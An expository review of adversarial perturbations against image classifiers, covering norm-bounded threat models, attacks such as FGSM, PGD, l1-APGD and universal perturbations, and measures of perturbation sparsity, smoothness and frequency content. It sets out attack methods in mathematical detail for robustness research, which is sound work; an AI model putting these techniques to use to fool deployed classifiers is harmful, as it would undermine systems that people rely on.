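# The shapes of adversarial perturbations and what norm-bounded robustness tests detect

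## What is an adversarial perturbation, and how are its size and shape measured?

An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input that causes a wrong output. The altered input is an adversarial example. The best-known examples are photographs changed so faintly that a person still recognises the object but the model misidentifies it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the earliest known adversarial attacks to 1988 and demonstrations against spam filters to 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found how to use a neural network's gradients to generate adversarial examples. Researchers have since produced them for speech, video, text and malware detectors.

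An attacker who could change an image without limit could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a truck, and a different answer from the model would then be correct. Researchers therefore allow only small changes, on the assumption that these leave the right answer the same. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) states this assumption explicitly. The size of a change can be measured in several ways, which can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. Two perturbations of equal size can also look nothing alike.

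### The attacker's problem

A computer represents a colour image as a list of numbers. An image of 32×32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each of its 1,024 pixels, so the list has D = 3,072 entries, or coordinates. Each coordinate ranges from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness), so the image x lies in [0,1]^D. Image files usually store these values in 255 equal steps, which is why fractions such as 8/255 are common in this literature.

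A classifier f turns x into one score per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. The correct class is y, and the perturbation δ is another list of D numbers, which the attacker adds to x. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, defines δ as successful if it belongs to a stated set of allowed perturbations and the top-scoring class for x + δ differs from y.

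Most attacks do not hunt for a wrong answer directly. They push up the loss L, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct class. (The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability.) The loss changes gradually as the image changes, so an attack can tell which direction is uphill. As Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, set it out, the attacker's problem is:

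maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ in [0,1]^D

Here ‖δ‖ₚ is the size of the perturbation in the chosen norm, ε is the maximum size allowed, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued for projected gradient descent (PGD) as the general-purpose way to solve this problem. The attack starts at a random point within the budget. It computes the gradient, which measures how fast the loss rises as each coordinate changes, and takes a short step in a direction that increases the loss. If the step leaves the allowed set, the attack moves to the nearest point inside, then repeats the process. To test how much the result depends on the starting point, they ran the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered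 tightly, without outliers. This is decent evidence that PGD finds about the worst point that a gradient-following search can reach, although they concede that a much worse, isolated point could exist that no such search would find.

PGD is a fixed-budget attack. The tester picks ε, and the attack tries to raise the model's loss as much as possible with a perturbation no larger than ε. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest δ that changes the model's answer. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of more than 100 attack implementations, sorts attacks into these two families and treats both as compromises between high loss and small perturbation size.

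### Threat models and access

A threat model is a full statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted actions. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must cause a particular one. In malware detection, the only error that matters may be classifying a malicious program as harmless. The norm and the budget limit the attacker's permitted actions.

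Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its parameters, and can therefore compute gradients. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its internals and can at most send it inputs and see the outputs. NIST divides black-box attacks into score-based attacks, which use the model's confidence in each class to estimate the gradient, and decision-based attacks, which receive only the final label. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also build a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge, and use the result against the real target, which often works. Grey-box attackers fall in between and may know, for instance, the architecture but not the parameters.

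Robustness tests usually give the attacker white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model, even though few real attackers have it. Carlini and colleagues explain that a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but not the reverse. They borrow this principle from cryptography, where designers assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and keep only the key secret.

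### Success rate, robust accuracy and adversarial training

Two scores summarise a test. The attack success rate at budget ε is the share of correctly classified images for which the attack finds an allowed perturbation that changes the answer. Robust accuracy is the share of all images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Clean accuracy, the share it gets right with no attack, links them:

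robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Cinà and colleagues instead divide by all images and count any image the model already gets wrong as a success with a perturbation of size zero, so their robust accuracy is one minus the success rate. The two conventions can give very different success rates. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) attacked a defended classifier that gets 8,174 of the 10,000 test images right in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes. The attack changed the answer on 12.1% of those 8,174, leaving a robust accuracy of about 72%. Under Cinà and colleagues' convention, the same attack has a success rate of 28%. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the model must classify the original image correctly for an adversarial example to count.

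Both scores depend on the budget ε. As the budget grows, robust accuracy falls from the clean accuracy towards zero, and a test at one budget measures only one point on this curve of accuracy against budget. A minimum-norm attack estimates the whole curve because it records, for each image, the size of the smallest perturbation it found that changed the answer. The usual summary is the median size, which is the budget at which half the attacks succeed.

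Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true figure, because an attack can fail to find a perturbation that works. A weak or badly tuned attack therefore makes a model look more robust than it is, and readers can't detect this from the score alone. Computing the true figure exactly is intractable in general. Croce and colleagues point out that for norm-bounded sets the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving that no allowed perturbation works on some share of the images, but that share is often far below the model's true robust accuracy.

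Adversarial training is the main defence. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as one formula with the attack inside it:

min over θ of the average, over training images, of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the model's parameters and S for the set of allowed perturbations. In each round of training, an attack such as PGD looks for the δ in S with the highest loss for each image, and the training step then adjusts θ to lower the loss on those altered images, with their correct labels. Their network for CIFAR-10 kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they ran. The price, according to NIST, is usually lower accuracy on clean images and much more computation, since every training step contains an attack.

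If the inner search always found the perturbation in S with the highest loss, and that loss were small everywhere, no perturbation in S could fool the model. This guarantee would cover only S, so a model trained on perturbations bounded in one norm (an "ℓ∞-trained" model, for example) has no such guarantee for changes outside that bound.

### Four measures of size

Four norms account for most of the work on images:

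- ℓ0: ‖δ‖₀ = the number of coordinates with δᵢ ≠ 0
- ℓ1: ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δ_D|, the sum of the absolute changes
- ℓ2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_D²), the ordinary straight-line length
- ℓ∞: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

The last three are mathematical norms. The ℓ0 count is called a norm only by custom, because doubling a perturbation should double its norm but doesn't change the count. The p in ‖δ‖ₚ need not be a whole number. The general formula is ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |δᵢ|^p)^(1/p), and Duhme and colleagues ran attacks for values of p from 1 to 2.

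Here are three perturbations of a 32×32 colour image whose channel values range from 0 to 1. The first raises or lowers every channel of every pixel by 8/255. The second changes all three channels of a single pixel by 1, which is possible only if each channel starts at 0 or 1. The third changes every channel in a 5×5 patch by 0.5.

| | ±8/255 everywhere | One pixel, by 1 | 5×5 patch, by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
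| ℓ∞ | 0.031 | 1 | 0.5 |
| ℓ2 | 1.74 | 1.73 | 4.33 |
| ℓ1 | 96.4 | 3 | 37.5 |
| ℓ0, in coordinates | 3,072 | 3 | 75 |
| ℓ0, in pixels | 1,024 | 1 | 25 |

When all the changed coordinates change by the same amount, the ℓ2 norm is that amount multiplied by the square root of the number of changed coordinates. A faint change of 8/255 to all 3,072 coordinates of an image has an ℓ2 norm of 8/255 × √3,072 ≈ 1.74, and a change of 1 to the three coordinates of a single pixel has an ℓ2 norm of 1 × √3 ≈ 1.73. The two changes are nearly the same size in ℓ2, but the single-pixel change is about 32 times larger in ℓ∞, while the change to the whole image is about 32 times larger in ℓ1.

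Budgets in different norms therefore allow different sets of perturbations. The film and the dot both fit within an ℓ2 budget of 1.75. Only the film fits within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and only the dot fits within an ℓ1 budget of 4, which Shirian and colleagues use for images of this size. The patch exceeds all three budgets.

This is why a claim of robustness has to name its norm and its budget. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to resist perturbations of up to 1.5 in ℓ2, which someone then fools with a perturbation below 0.1 in ℓ∞. They say this result is worth publishing but does not break the defence, because the claim did not cover ℓ∞. On a 32×32 colour image, a change of 0.1 in every coordinate has an ℓ2 length of 5.5, far above the 1.5 limit.

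The last two rows of the table differ because some papers count coordinates and others count pixels. The same dot has an ℓ0 size of 3 in coordinates or 1 in pixels.

### How unevenly the change is spread

A norm reduces a perturbation's 3,072 numbers to one, which loses much of the information about the perturbation. Shirian and colleagues note that an ℓ1 budget fixes the total change but not how that change is distributed over the image. Describing the distribution requires a second kind of measure.

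The ℓ0 count, which is the number of coordinates a perturbation changes, can misrepresent how sparse the perturbation is because it treats a change of 0.0001 the same as a change of 1. Suppose an attacker makes a large change to one pixel of a 32×32 color image, altering its three color values, and also shifts every other coordinate by 1/255, the smallest step that most image files can record. The count rises from 3 to 3,072, the same as for a perturbation spread evenly across the image, even though the change to the one pixel is still by far the largest.

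Signal processing met this problem earlier. Lopes (2012), in *Estimating Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing*, a paper on reconstructing signals from few measurements, proposed a stable replacement for the count:

effective support = ‖δ‖₁² / ‖δ‖₂²

The effective support lies between 1 and D, and rescaling the perturbation does not change it. It never exceeds the ℓ0 count and equals it only when all the nonzero changes have the same magnitude. If k coordinates change a lot and the rest hardly at all, it is close to k. Each of the three perturbations in the table has changes of a single magnitude, so their effective supports equal their ℓ0 counts: 3,072 for the film, 3 for the dot and 75 for the patch. Effective support is also called numerical sparsity or the participation ratio.

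Two further descriptions are easier to picture. One is the peak, which is just ‖δ‖∞. The other is the share of the total change that falls in the top 1% of coordinates:

top-1% share = (sum of the largest ⌈0.01·D⌉ values of |δᵢ|) / ‖δ‖₁

With D = 3,072, that means the 31 largest changes. A perturbation is concentrated if this share is high, even if the other coordinates are not exactly zero. The share does not measure how the change is divided among those 31 coordinates, so one altered pixel and ten altered pixels both have a share of 100%.

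Economists have measured uneven distributions for a century, and their main tool carries over directly. Sort the magnitudes |δᵢ| from smallest to largest and call them c₁ to c_D. The Gini index is:

Gini = 1 − 2 · Σₖ (cₖ / ‖δ‖₁) · (D − k + ½) / D

It is 0 when all the changes are equal and approaches 1 as a single coordinate takes everything. If m coordinates change equally and the others stay put, the formula reduces to 1 − m/D. The Hoyer measure covers the same range with the ratio of two norms:

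Hoyer = (√D − ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂) / (√D − 1)

The fraction ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the effective support. For images of the same size, the Hoyer measure and effective support therefore rank perturbations identically, so reporting both adds no information.

*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) checked fifteen measures of sparsity against six requirements. For instance, shifting magnitude from a large coordinate to a small one should lower sparsity, and adding zero coordinates should raise it. Only the Gini index met all six. The Hoyer measure failed only the requirement that duplicating the whole list should leave sparsity unchanged, which is irrelevant for images with a fixed number of coordinates. The ℓ0 count met two. It gives the lists 0, 1, 3, 5 and 0, 2, 3, 4 the same value because both have three nonzero entries.

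The Gini index passes all six tests, but it may not be the right choice for every question. The next table adds a perturbation that combines the dot with a shift of 1/255 everywhere else.

| | ±8/255 everywhere | One pixel, by 1 | 5×5 patch, by 0.5 | One pixel by 1, the rest by 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, in coordinates | 3,072 | 3 | 75 | 3,072 |
| Effective support | 3,072 | 3 | 75 | 74 |
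| Top-1% share | 1% | 100% | 41% | 21% |
| Gini | 0 | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.20 |
| Hoyer | 0 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The last perturbation is about as sparse as the patch when measured by effective support or Hoyer, but the Gini index puts it much closer to the uniform film. The 3,069 tiny shifts add up to 80% of the total change, and the Gini index counts them heavily. They matter less in effective support, which divides by a sum of squares that the three big changes dominate. The Gini index is therefore misleading here for anyone who cares about the visible dot. Duhme and colleagues use both Gini and Hoyer, and argue that a sparsity measure for attacks should ignore tiny changes because people cannot see them. On this example, that argument favors Hoyer over Gini.

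Lopes later showed that the count and the effective support belong to one family. Lopes (2015), in *Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing*, defines a measure for every q from 0 to infinity:

s_q = (‖δ‖_q / ‖δ‖₁)^(q/(1−q))

At q = 0 this is the ℓ0 count, and at q = 2 it is the effective support. In the limit of large q it becomes the total change divided by the largest single change. Small changes count for less as q increases. For the perturbation in the last column, the value falls from 3,072 at q = 0 to 74 at q = 2 and 15 in the limit, while for the patch it is 75 at every q. Shirian and colleagues report peak, top shares and effective support separately because they measure different features of a perturbation and do not necessarily change together.

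### Where the changes lie

Scattering the patch's 75 changed coordinates at random over the image leaves every figure in the second table unchanged, along with ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Hurley and Rickard make this a basic condition on any sparsity measure, requiring that reordering the coordinates not alter the result. The measures also ignore the sign of each change because they use only magnitudes. In an image, however, a compact square looks plainly different from scattered coloured specks.

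Smoothness is one way of bringing position back in. Duhme and colleagues found no established smoothness measure for adversarial perturbations, so they built three. Two rest on the observation that smoothing hardly alters something already smooth:

smoothness = −∫ e^(−α) · |C_α(δ) − δ| dα, for α from 0 upwards

C_α(δ) is the perturbation after smoothing of strength α, and the factor e^(−α) stops the heaviest smoothing from dominating the total. One version uses a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The other uses a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail and keeps broad variations. The third measure uses a first-order Taylor approximation to predict each pixel by extending the slope at its neighbours in a straight line. Its value is the negative of the ℓ2 length of the prediction errors. All three measures have a maximum of 0, for a perfectly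 smooth perturbation, and fall as the perturbation gets rougher.

These measures can distinguish between perturbations with identical norms, effective support, Gini index and Hoyer measure, such as two versions of the film of ±8/255. If every sign is positive, the film brightens the whole picture slightly and evenly, and its smoothness is 0 apart from edge effects. If the signs alternate like the squares of a chessboard, the film is about as rough as a perturbation of that size can be.

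Smoothness scores, unlike the sparsity measures, depend on a perturbation's strength as well as its pattern. Halving a perturbation halves the difference that smoothing makes, so the weaker version counts as smoother even though its pattern is the same. Comparisons are therefore meaningful only between perturbations of similar size or similar effect. Duhme and colleagues handle this by choosing each budget so that the attack cuts the model's accuracy to a third of its normal value.

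Contiguity asks a cruder question, whether the changed pixels touch. Join any two changed pixels that share an edge, find the largest connected group, and divide its size by the number of changed pixels:

contiguity = (pixels in the largest connected group) / (all changed pixels)

The 5×5 patch scores 1, while 25 scattered pixels, no two of them adjacent, score 1/25. The measure does not depend on how large each change is, so a barely visible change to every pixel in the image also scores 1. This makes it fragile in the same way as the ℓ0 count, and in practice it needs a threshold below which a change does not count.

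Smoothness and contiguity measure how the changed coordinates are arranged relative to one another, but not what image content they cover. Moving a patch from an empty corner of the image to the middle of the object does not change either score, apart from edge effects.

### Two meanings of "concentration"

The word "concentration" also has an unrelated meaning in research on adversarial examples. Concentration of measure is a fact about geometry in many dimensions. If a region covers half the surface of a sphere with thousands of dimensions, almost every other point on the sphere lies within a short distance of that region. Theorists have used such results to argue that if a classifier makes some errors, most inputs must have an error close by.

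Shirian and colleagues use "concentration" for the way a single perturbation divides its total change among coordinates. They distinguish this from the concentration of volume in a space, where the theorem concerns how far a typical point lies from a set. A small ℓ2 distance to an error does not show whether the perturbation that reaches it changes one pixel or all 1,024.

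## Why does each norm produce perturbations of a different shape?

The film, the dot and the patch are made-up examples, but real attacks produce similar shapes. An attack with an ℓ∞ budget usually returns a faint film over the whole image, and one with an ℓ1 budget returns a scatter of strong dots. These shapes follow from how each norm measures the size of a change, not from anything programmed into the attack, and we can derive them with a short calculation.

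### The best perturbation for a linear model

Close to an image x, the loss behaves roughly like a linear function of the perturbation:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_Dδ_D

Here g is the gradient of the loss, with one entry for each coordinate. The attacker's gain is the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ, which the attacker tries to make as large as the budget allows.

Under ℓ∞, each coordinate can change by up to ε, regardless of how much the others change. The best choice is to move every coordinate by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss, so δ = ε·sign(g). A coordinate that hardly affects the loss moves as far as the most sensitive one. The gain is ε‖g‖₁.

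An ℓ2 constraint limits the sum of the squared changes to all coordinates. Doubling the change to one coordinate quadruples its contribution to that sum, so the best perturbation spreads the change across coordinates, with larger changes to the more sensitive ones. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no perturbation of length ε can gain more than ε‖g‖₂, and δ = ε·g/‖g‖₂, a scaled copy of the gradient g, reaches that limit.

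Under ℓ1, the coordinates also share a limit, but each change counts toward it in proportion to its size. Shifting some of the change from a less sensitive coordinate to a more sensitive one always raises the gain, so the whole change goes to the coordinate with the largest |gᵢ|, and the gain is ε‖g‖∞. In an image, that coordinate soon reaches 0 or 1, and the rest of the change goes to the coordinate with the next largest |gᵢ|.

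Each budget norm thus has a dual norm, which measures the gradient. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is its own dual. The dual norm also determines the smallest budget with which an attack can succeed. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) prove in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* that if a two-class linear classifier with weights w gives the right answer by a margin m, no perturbation with ℓ∞ size below m/‖w‖₁ or ℓ2 size below m/‖w‖₂ can change that answer.

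### A worked example with four coordinates

In this example, a model has four inputs and the gradient g = (4, 2, 1, 1). The budgets below are comparable in that changing every coordinate by 0.1 uses up each one exactly.

| Budget | Best perturbation | Gain | Effective support |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ of 0.1 | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.8 | 4 |
| ℓ2 of 0.2 | (0.17, 0.09, 0.04, 0.04) | 0.94 | 2.9 |
| ℓ1 of 0.4 | (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 1.6 | 1 |
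| ℓ1 of 0.4, no coordinate above 0.2 | (0.2, 0.2, 0, 0) | 1.2 | 2 |

The uniform perturbation is allowed in every row and always gains 0.8. Any gain above 0.8 comes from changing some coordinates more than others. Under ℓ1, this doubles the gain, because the largest entry of the gradient, 4, is twice the average entry, 2.

If g = (1, 1, 1, 1), concentrating the change has no advantage. An ℓ1 budget of 0.4 gains 0.4 whether it goes to one coordinate, two or all four. In general, an ℓ1 budget of ε spread evenly over the k most sensitive coordinates gains ε times the average of their gradients, so concentration helps only to the extent that the gradient is uneven. If hundreds of coordinates have gradients close to the largest, an attack can spread its change over them and lose little of its effect. This may be why Shirian and colleagues could cap the change per coordinate on undefended models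 and keep most of the attacks' success.

### Why a faint film is enough, and noise is not

The ℓ∞ gain is a sum over all coordinates, so it grows with the size of the image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) made this the core of its explanation. If the gradient entries have an average magnitude of m, changing each of n coordinates by ε gives a gain of εmn. At ε = 8/255, the gain is about 96m for a 32×32 colour image and about 4,700m for a 224×224 one, although each coordinate changes by the same small amount in both.

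"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" introduced the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that adds ε·sign(g) to the input, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that input. For logistic regression, which is linear, the method finds exactly the most damaging perturbation that changes no pixel by more than ε. In the paper, a logistic regression trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images perturbed with ε = 0.25.

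Random noise of the same size raises the loss far less than the attack does. Suppose each coordinate moves by +ε or −ε at random, with equal probability. This noise matches the attack's perturbation in all four norms, in effective support and in the Gini index, and differs only in which coordinates go up and which go down. About half its changes raise the loss and half lower it. The average change in loss is therefore zero, and the loss typically rises or falls by about ε‖g‖₂, while the attack raises it by ε‖g‖₁. When all the gradient entries have equal magnitude, the attack's effect is √D times as large as the noise's typical effect, or about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image.

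Random and sign-gradient perturbations also differ in how much they help as training data. In tests by Goodfellow and colleagues, one type of undefended network misclassified 89.4% of digits with sign-gradient perturbations. Training on random ±ε noise lowered the error rate only to 86.2%, while training on sign-gradient examples lowered it to 17.9%.

### Projected gradient descent under ℓ∞ and ℓ2

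A single large step is only as reliable as the linear approximation it uses. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this approximation along straight lines from an image and found that the networks' outputs change slope more often in the sign-gradient direction than in a random one. The paper presents this as a refutation of the linear explanation. The result does count against relying on one long step, but the derivation above needs the model to be linear only over a short distance. Mądry and colleagues found that successful perturbations align less with the original gradient as the budget grows, and that some point against it.

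Projected gradient descent recomputes the gradient after each short step. For an ℓ∞ budget, each step adds α·sign(gradient) to δ, where α is the step size. The attack then clips each δᵢ so that δᵢ stays between −ε and ε and xᵢ + δᵢ stays between 0 and 1.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) uses typical settings, training CIFAR-10 models against attacks that take ten steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. A coordinate can cross its whole range, from −8/255 to 8/255, in eight such steps, so if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout, it ends at its limit wherever it started. Only coordinates whose gradient changes sign can finish between the limits, so the perturbation has nearly the same magnitude everywhere, as in the linear model.

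For an ℓ2 budget, each step adds α·g/‖g‖₂ instead, and the attack shrinks the whole perturbation if it is longer than ε. Shrinking preserves the proportions between coordinates, so the perturbation keeps the unevenness of the gradients.

The norm fixes the general shape of a perturbation but not its particular pattern, and many different perturbations of one image can succeed. When Mądry and colleagues restarted the ℓ∞ attack from many random points around the same image, the perturbations it reached had similar losses but were almost at right angles to one another and about as far apart as two random points within the budget.

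### Why ℓ1 attacks must respect the pixel range

Projected gradient descent is harder to adapt to ℓ1 because the best linear step changes only one coordinate. An attack of 100 steps could therefore alter at most 100 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 coordinates. Earlier attacks changed more coordinates per step as a practical shortcut. SLIDE, for example, changes the 1% of coordinates with the largest gradients, all by the same amount.

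*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gave a better reason for spreading the step, which is that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. A coordinate at 0.9 can rise by only 0.1, so the best step moves the most sensitive coordinate to its limit, then the next, until the budget runs out. Suppose g is again (4, 2, 1, 1), the ℓ1 budget is 0.4, and the image is (0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The first coordinate can rise by 0.1 and the second takes the other 0.3, for a gain of 1.0, compared with 1.6 if pixel values had no limits. A coordinate with a random value has room for a change of 0.5 on average. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 12, Croce and Hein calculate that the ideal step changes about 25 coordinates.

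The pixel range also matters when the attack brings an oversized perturbation back within the budget. Earlier ℓ1 attacks first reduced the perturbation to the ℓ1 budget and then clipped the image to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping removes part of the perturbation, and the attack does not use the freed budget to change other pixels.

Suppose an attack tries to raise the first two coordinates of the image above by 0.6 and 0.4. Subtracting 0.3 from each change gives the nearest perturbation with an ℓ1 size of 0.4, which raises the coordinates by 0.3 and 0.1. Clipping then reduces the first change to 0.1, so the attack uses only half its budget and gains 0.6.

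The exact method imposes both limits together. In the notation of Shirian and colleagues, for a proposed perturbation v it returns:

zᵢ = clip( sign(vᵢ) · max(|vᵢ| − λ, 0), from −xᵢ to 1 − xᵢ )

Here λ is a single number, chosen so that the changes after clipping add up to the budget. If clipping alone brings the total within the budget, λ is 0. In the example, λ is 0.1, which leaves changes of 0.1 and 0.3. The attack uses its whole budget and gains 1.0, the largest gain possible.

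Croce and Hein prove that the two-stage method never ends farther from the original image than the exact method, and usually ends nearer. The gap is largest for sparse steps, which ℓ1 attacks need. In simulations with steps that changed fewer than 50 coordinates, the two-stage method ended well inside the budget, so the attack effectively couldn't reach part of the allowed set. The exact method takes about as long to compute, and it strengthened earlier attacks in nearly every comparison. The same problem exists in principle for ℓ2 and ℓ∞, but the usual budgets, 0.5 and 8/255 respectively, are so small that the limits on pixel values seldom affect the result.

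Their own attack, ℓ1-APGD, combines the exact projection with steps whose sparsity adapts:

- The first steps change a fifth of all coordinates, to explore widely.
- At regular checkpoints, the attack counts the coordinates that its best perturbation so far has changed, and sets the next steps to change two thirds as many.
- The step size starts at the full budget. It shrinks when the perturbation has stopped getting sparser. Otherwise it returns to the full budget, and the search restarts from the best point found.
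- The main version spends 30% of its steps with three times the budget, 30% with twice the budget and only the last 40% with the real one, because good starting points are easier to find in the larger sets.

By the end, its steps change about 25 coordinates on average, close to the theoretical figure, although nothing in the program enforces this.

An ℓ2-trained CIFAR-10 model had 32.3% robust accuracy against 100 steps of SLIDE and 27.1% against 100 steps of ℓ1-APGD. Some published figures fell much further, including one defence's reported ℓ1 robust accuracy, which dropped from 59.6% to under 8% against ℓ1-APGD with several restarts and two loss functions.

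The variety of shapes also mattered in training. Earlier attempts to train models against ℓ1 attacks alone had failed, and one such model had a robust accuracy below 8% at a budget of 12. Croce and Hein have no firm explanation, but they suspect that the standard attack produced perturbations of nearly constant sparsity, so the models learned to resist only those. They trained a model on ℓ1-APGD, which varies the sparsity as it runs, and its robust accuracy was about 60%.

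### One pattern for many images

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single dense perturbation can work on most images. If dense perturbations were a kind of noise, one made for one image would be of little use on another. The method goes through a set of photographs one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation fails on a photograph, the method adds the smallest change that alters the label there, then brings the total back within the budget.

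With an ℓ∞ limit of 10 on the 0–255 scale, the perturbations changed the labels of 78% to 94% of unseen photographs, depending on which of six networks they attacked. The photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. A perturbation computed for one of the networks also changed at least 53% of the labels given by each of the others.

These networks are outdated, but they still provide the clearest available comparison with noise. On one network, the universal perturbation changed 85% of labels, while random noise of the same ℓ2 norm changed 10%. That norm was about 4% of the norm of an average image.

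The proposed explanation is geometric. For a large sample of images, most of the smallest successful perturbations lay close to a small set of shared directions. A random mixture of the 100 most important directions changed the labels of 38% of new images, nearly four times the rate for ordinary noise. The network is thus vulnerable along the same directions for many images, and the universal perturbation is a particularly effective combination of them.

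Newer models have the same weakness. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, a family of models that learn from captioned images and can sort images into classes described in words. They built a single perturbation against a pool of up to 64 CLIP models, focusing at each step on the models it fooled least. With an ℓ∞ limit of 12/255, the perturbation cut accuracy by an average of 76% across eight image collections and nine CLIP models outside the pool, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

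Many of the patterns look like buildings mixed with nonsensical lettering. This surprised Huang and colleagues, because perturbations designed only to cause some wrong answer usually look meaningless to people. The models associate the patterns with unrelated concepts such as cheese, rather than with buildings. The structure seems to come from the training data, since models trained on satellite images yielded patterns that resemble satellite images. Attacks with clearer patterns tended to work better.

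### Fine grain or broad waves?

Any perturbation is a sum of waves. Low frequencies vary broadly across the image, and high frequencies change from one pixel to the next. Noise drawn independently for each pixel contains all frequencies equally. For years many researchers thought of adversarial perturbations as high-frequency noise, and some defences tried to remove it by blurring or compressing the image. The 2023 survey *It Is All About Data* still lists a finding that high frequencies dominate successful universal perturbations.

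Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, argued that this belief came from testing mostly on CIFAR-10. They measured which frequencies in a perturbation most affected a model's output, and ran attacks restricted to one frequency at a time. High frequencies mattered most on standard CIFAR-10 models, while low and middle frequencies mattered most on ImageNet and the smaller Tiny ImageNet. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) added that the model matters as well as the data: perturbations were more concentrated in low frequencies when the model they attacked relied more on those frequencies.

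The norm also affects a perturbation's frequency content. Maiya and colleagues point out that taking the sign of a gradient turns some of its low-frequency content into high-frequency content. For example, a gradient that rises gently from negative on the left of an image to positive on the right becomes −ε on one side and +ε on the other, with a hard edge between them. An ℓ2 step only rescales the gradient, so it adds no such edge.

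Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared two types of network in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*. They filtered the fine detail out of finished adversarial images and then gradually restored it. With only the lowest frequencies, convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, did equally badly on attacked and clean images. As detail returned, their accuracy on attacked images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero, so the attack was in the middle and high frequencies. Transformers, which compare patches from across the whole image, did 10 to 20 points worse on attacked images than on clean ones even at low frequencies.

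Blurring an image also removes information that the model needs, which makes such tests hard to interpret. In a second experiment, they avoided this problem by combining the lower frequencies of an attacked image with the higher frequencies of the clean one, so that no band was missing. Accuracy fell gradually as the share from the attacked image grew, both for a standard convolutional network and for an adversarially trained version of it.

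Chen and colleagues found that high frequencies mattered for convolutional networks even on Tiny ImageNet, where Maiya and colleagues had found that low and middle ones did. But the two experiments measured different things. Filtering a finished attack shows which frequencies that attack used, while restricting an attack shows which frequencies could have been enough, and several bands may each be enough. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255 on a model that handles both images and text succeeded on 79% of 400 samples when restricted to low frequencies and on 82% when restricted to high ones.

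Restricted attacks can also understate how damaging perturbations in a band can be, so a failed attack is weak evidence that the band is safe. *Frame the adversary* (2026) notes that most of these attacks simply filter the perturbation or its gradient during the search, which does not guarantee that they find the most damaging perturbation the band allows.

Adversarial training changes the pattern most clearly on CIFAR-10, where Huang, Chen and Lin found that attacks on an adversarially trained model put much less weight on high frequencies than attacks on a standard one. Maiya and colleagues had found that high-frequency attacks worked better on standard CIFAR-10 models, while low-frequency attacks worked better on adversarially trained ones. On ImageNet, where low and middle frequencies already dominated, adversarial training only concentrated the pattern further.

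Adversarial training may also make perturbations easier to recognise. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that the weights of their adversarially trained digit network became more localised and interpretable. Perturbations follow gradients, which are computed from the weights, so the perturbations probably show some of this structure too.

### The solver and the loss also shape the result

Two attacks with the same norm and budget can return perturbations of different shapes. *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) measured this on 500 ImageNet photographs, using the ratio ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂, the square root of the effective support. It compared APGD, an adaptive form of projected gradient descent, with PWCF, a general-purpose solver for constrained problems. Each solver maximised either the cross-entropy loss or the margin loss, which is the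 highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class.

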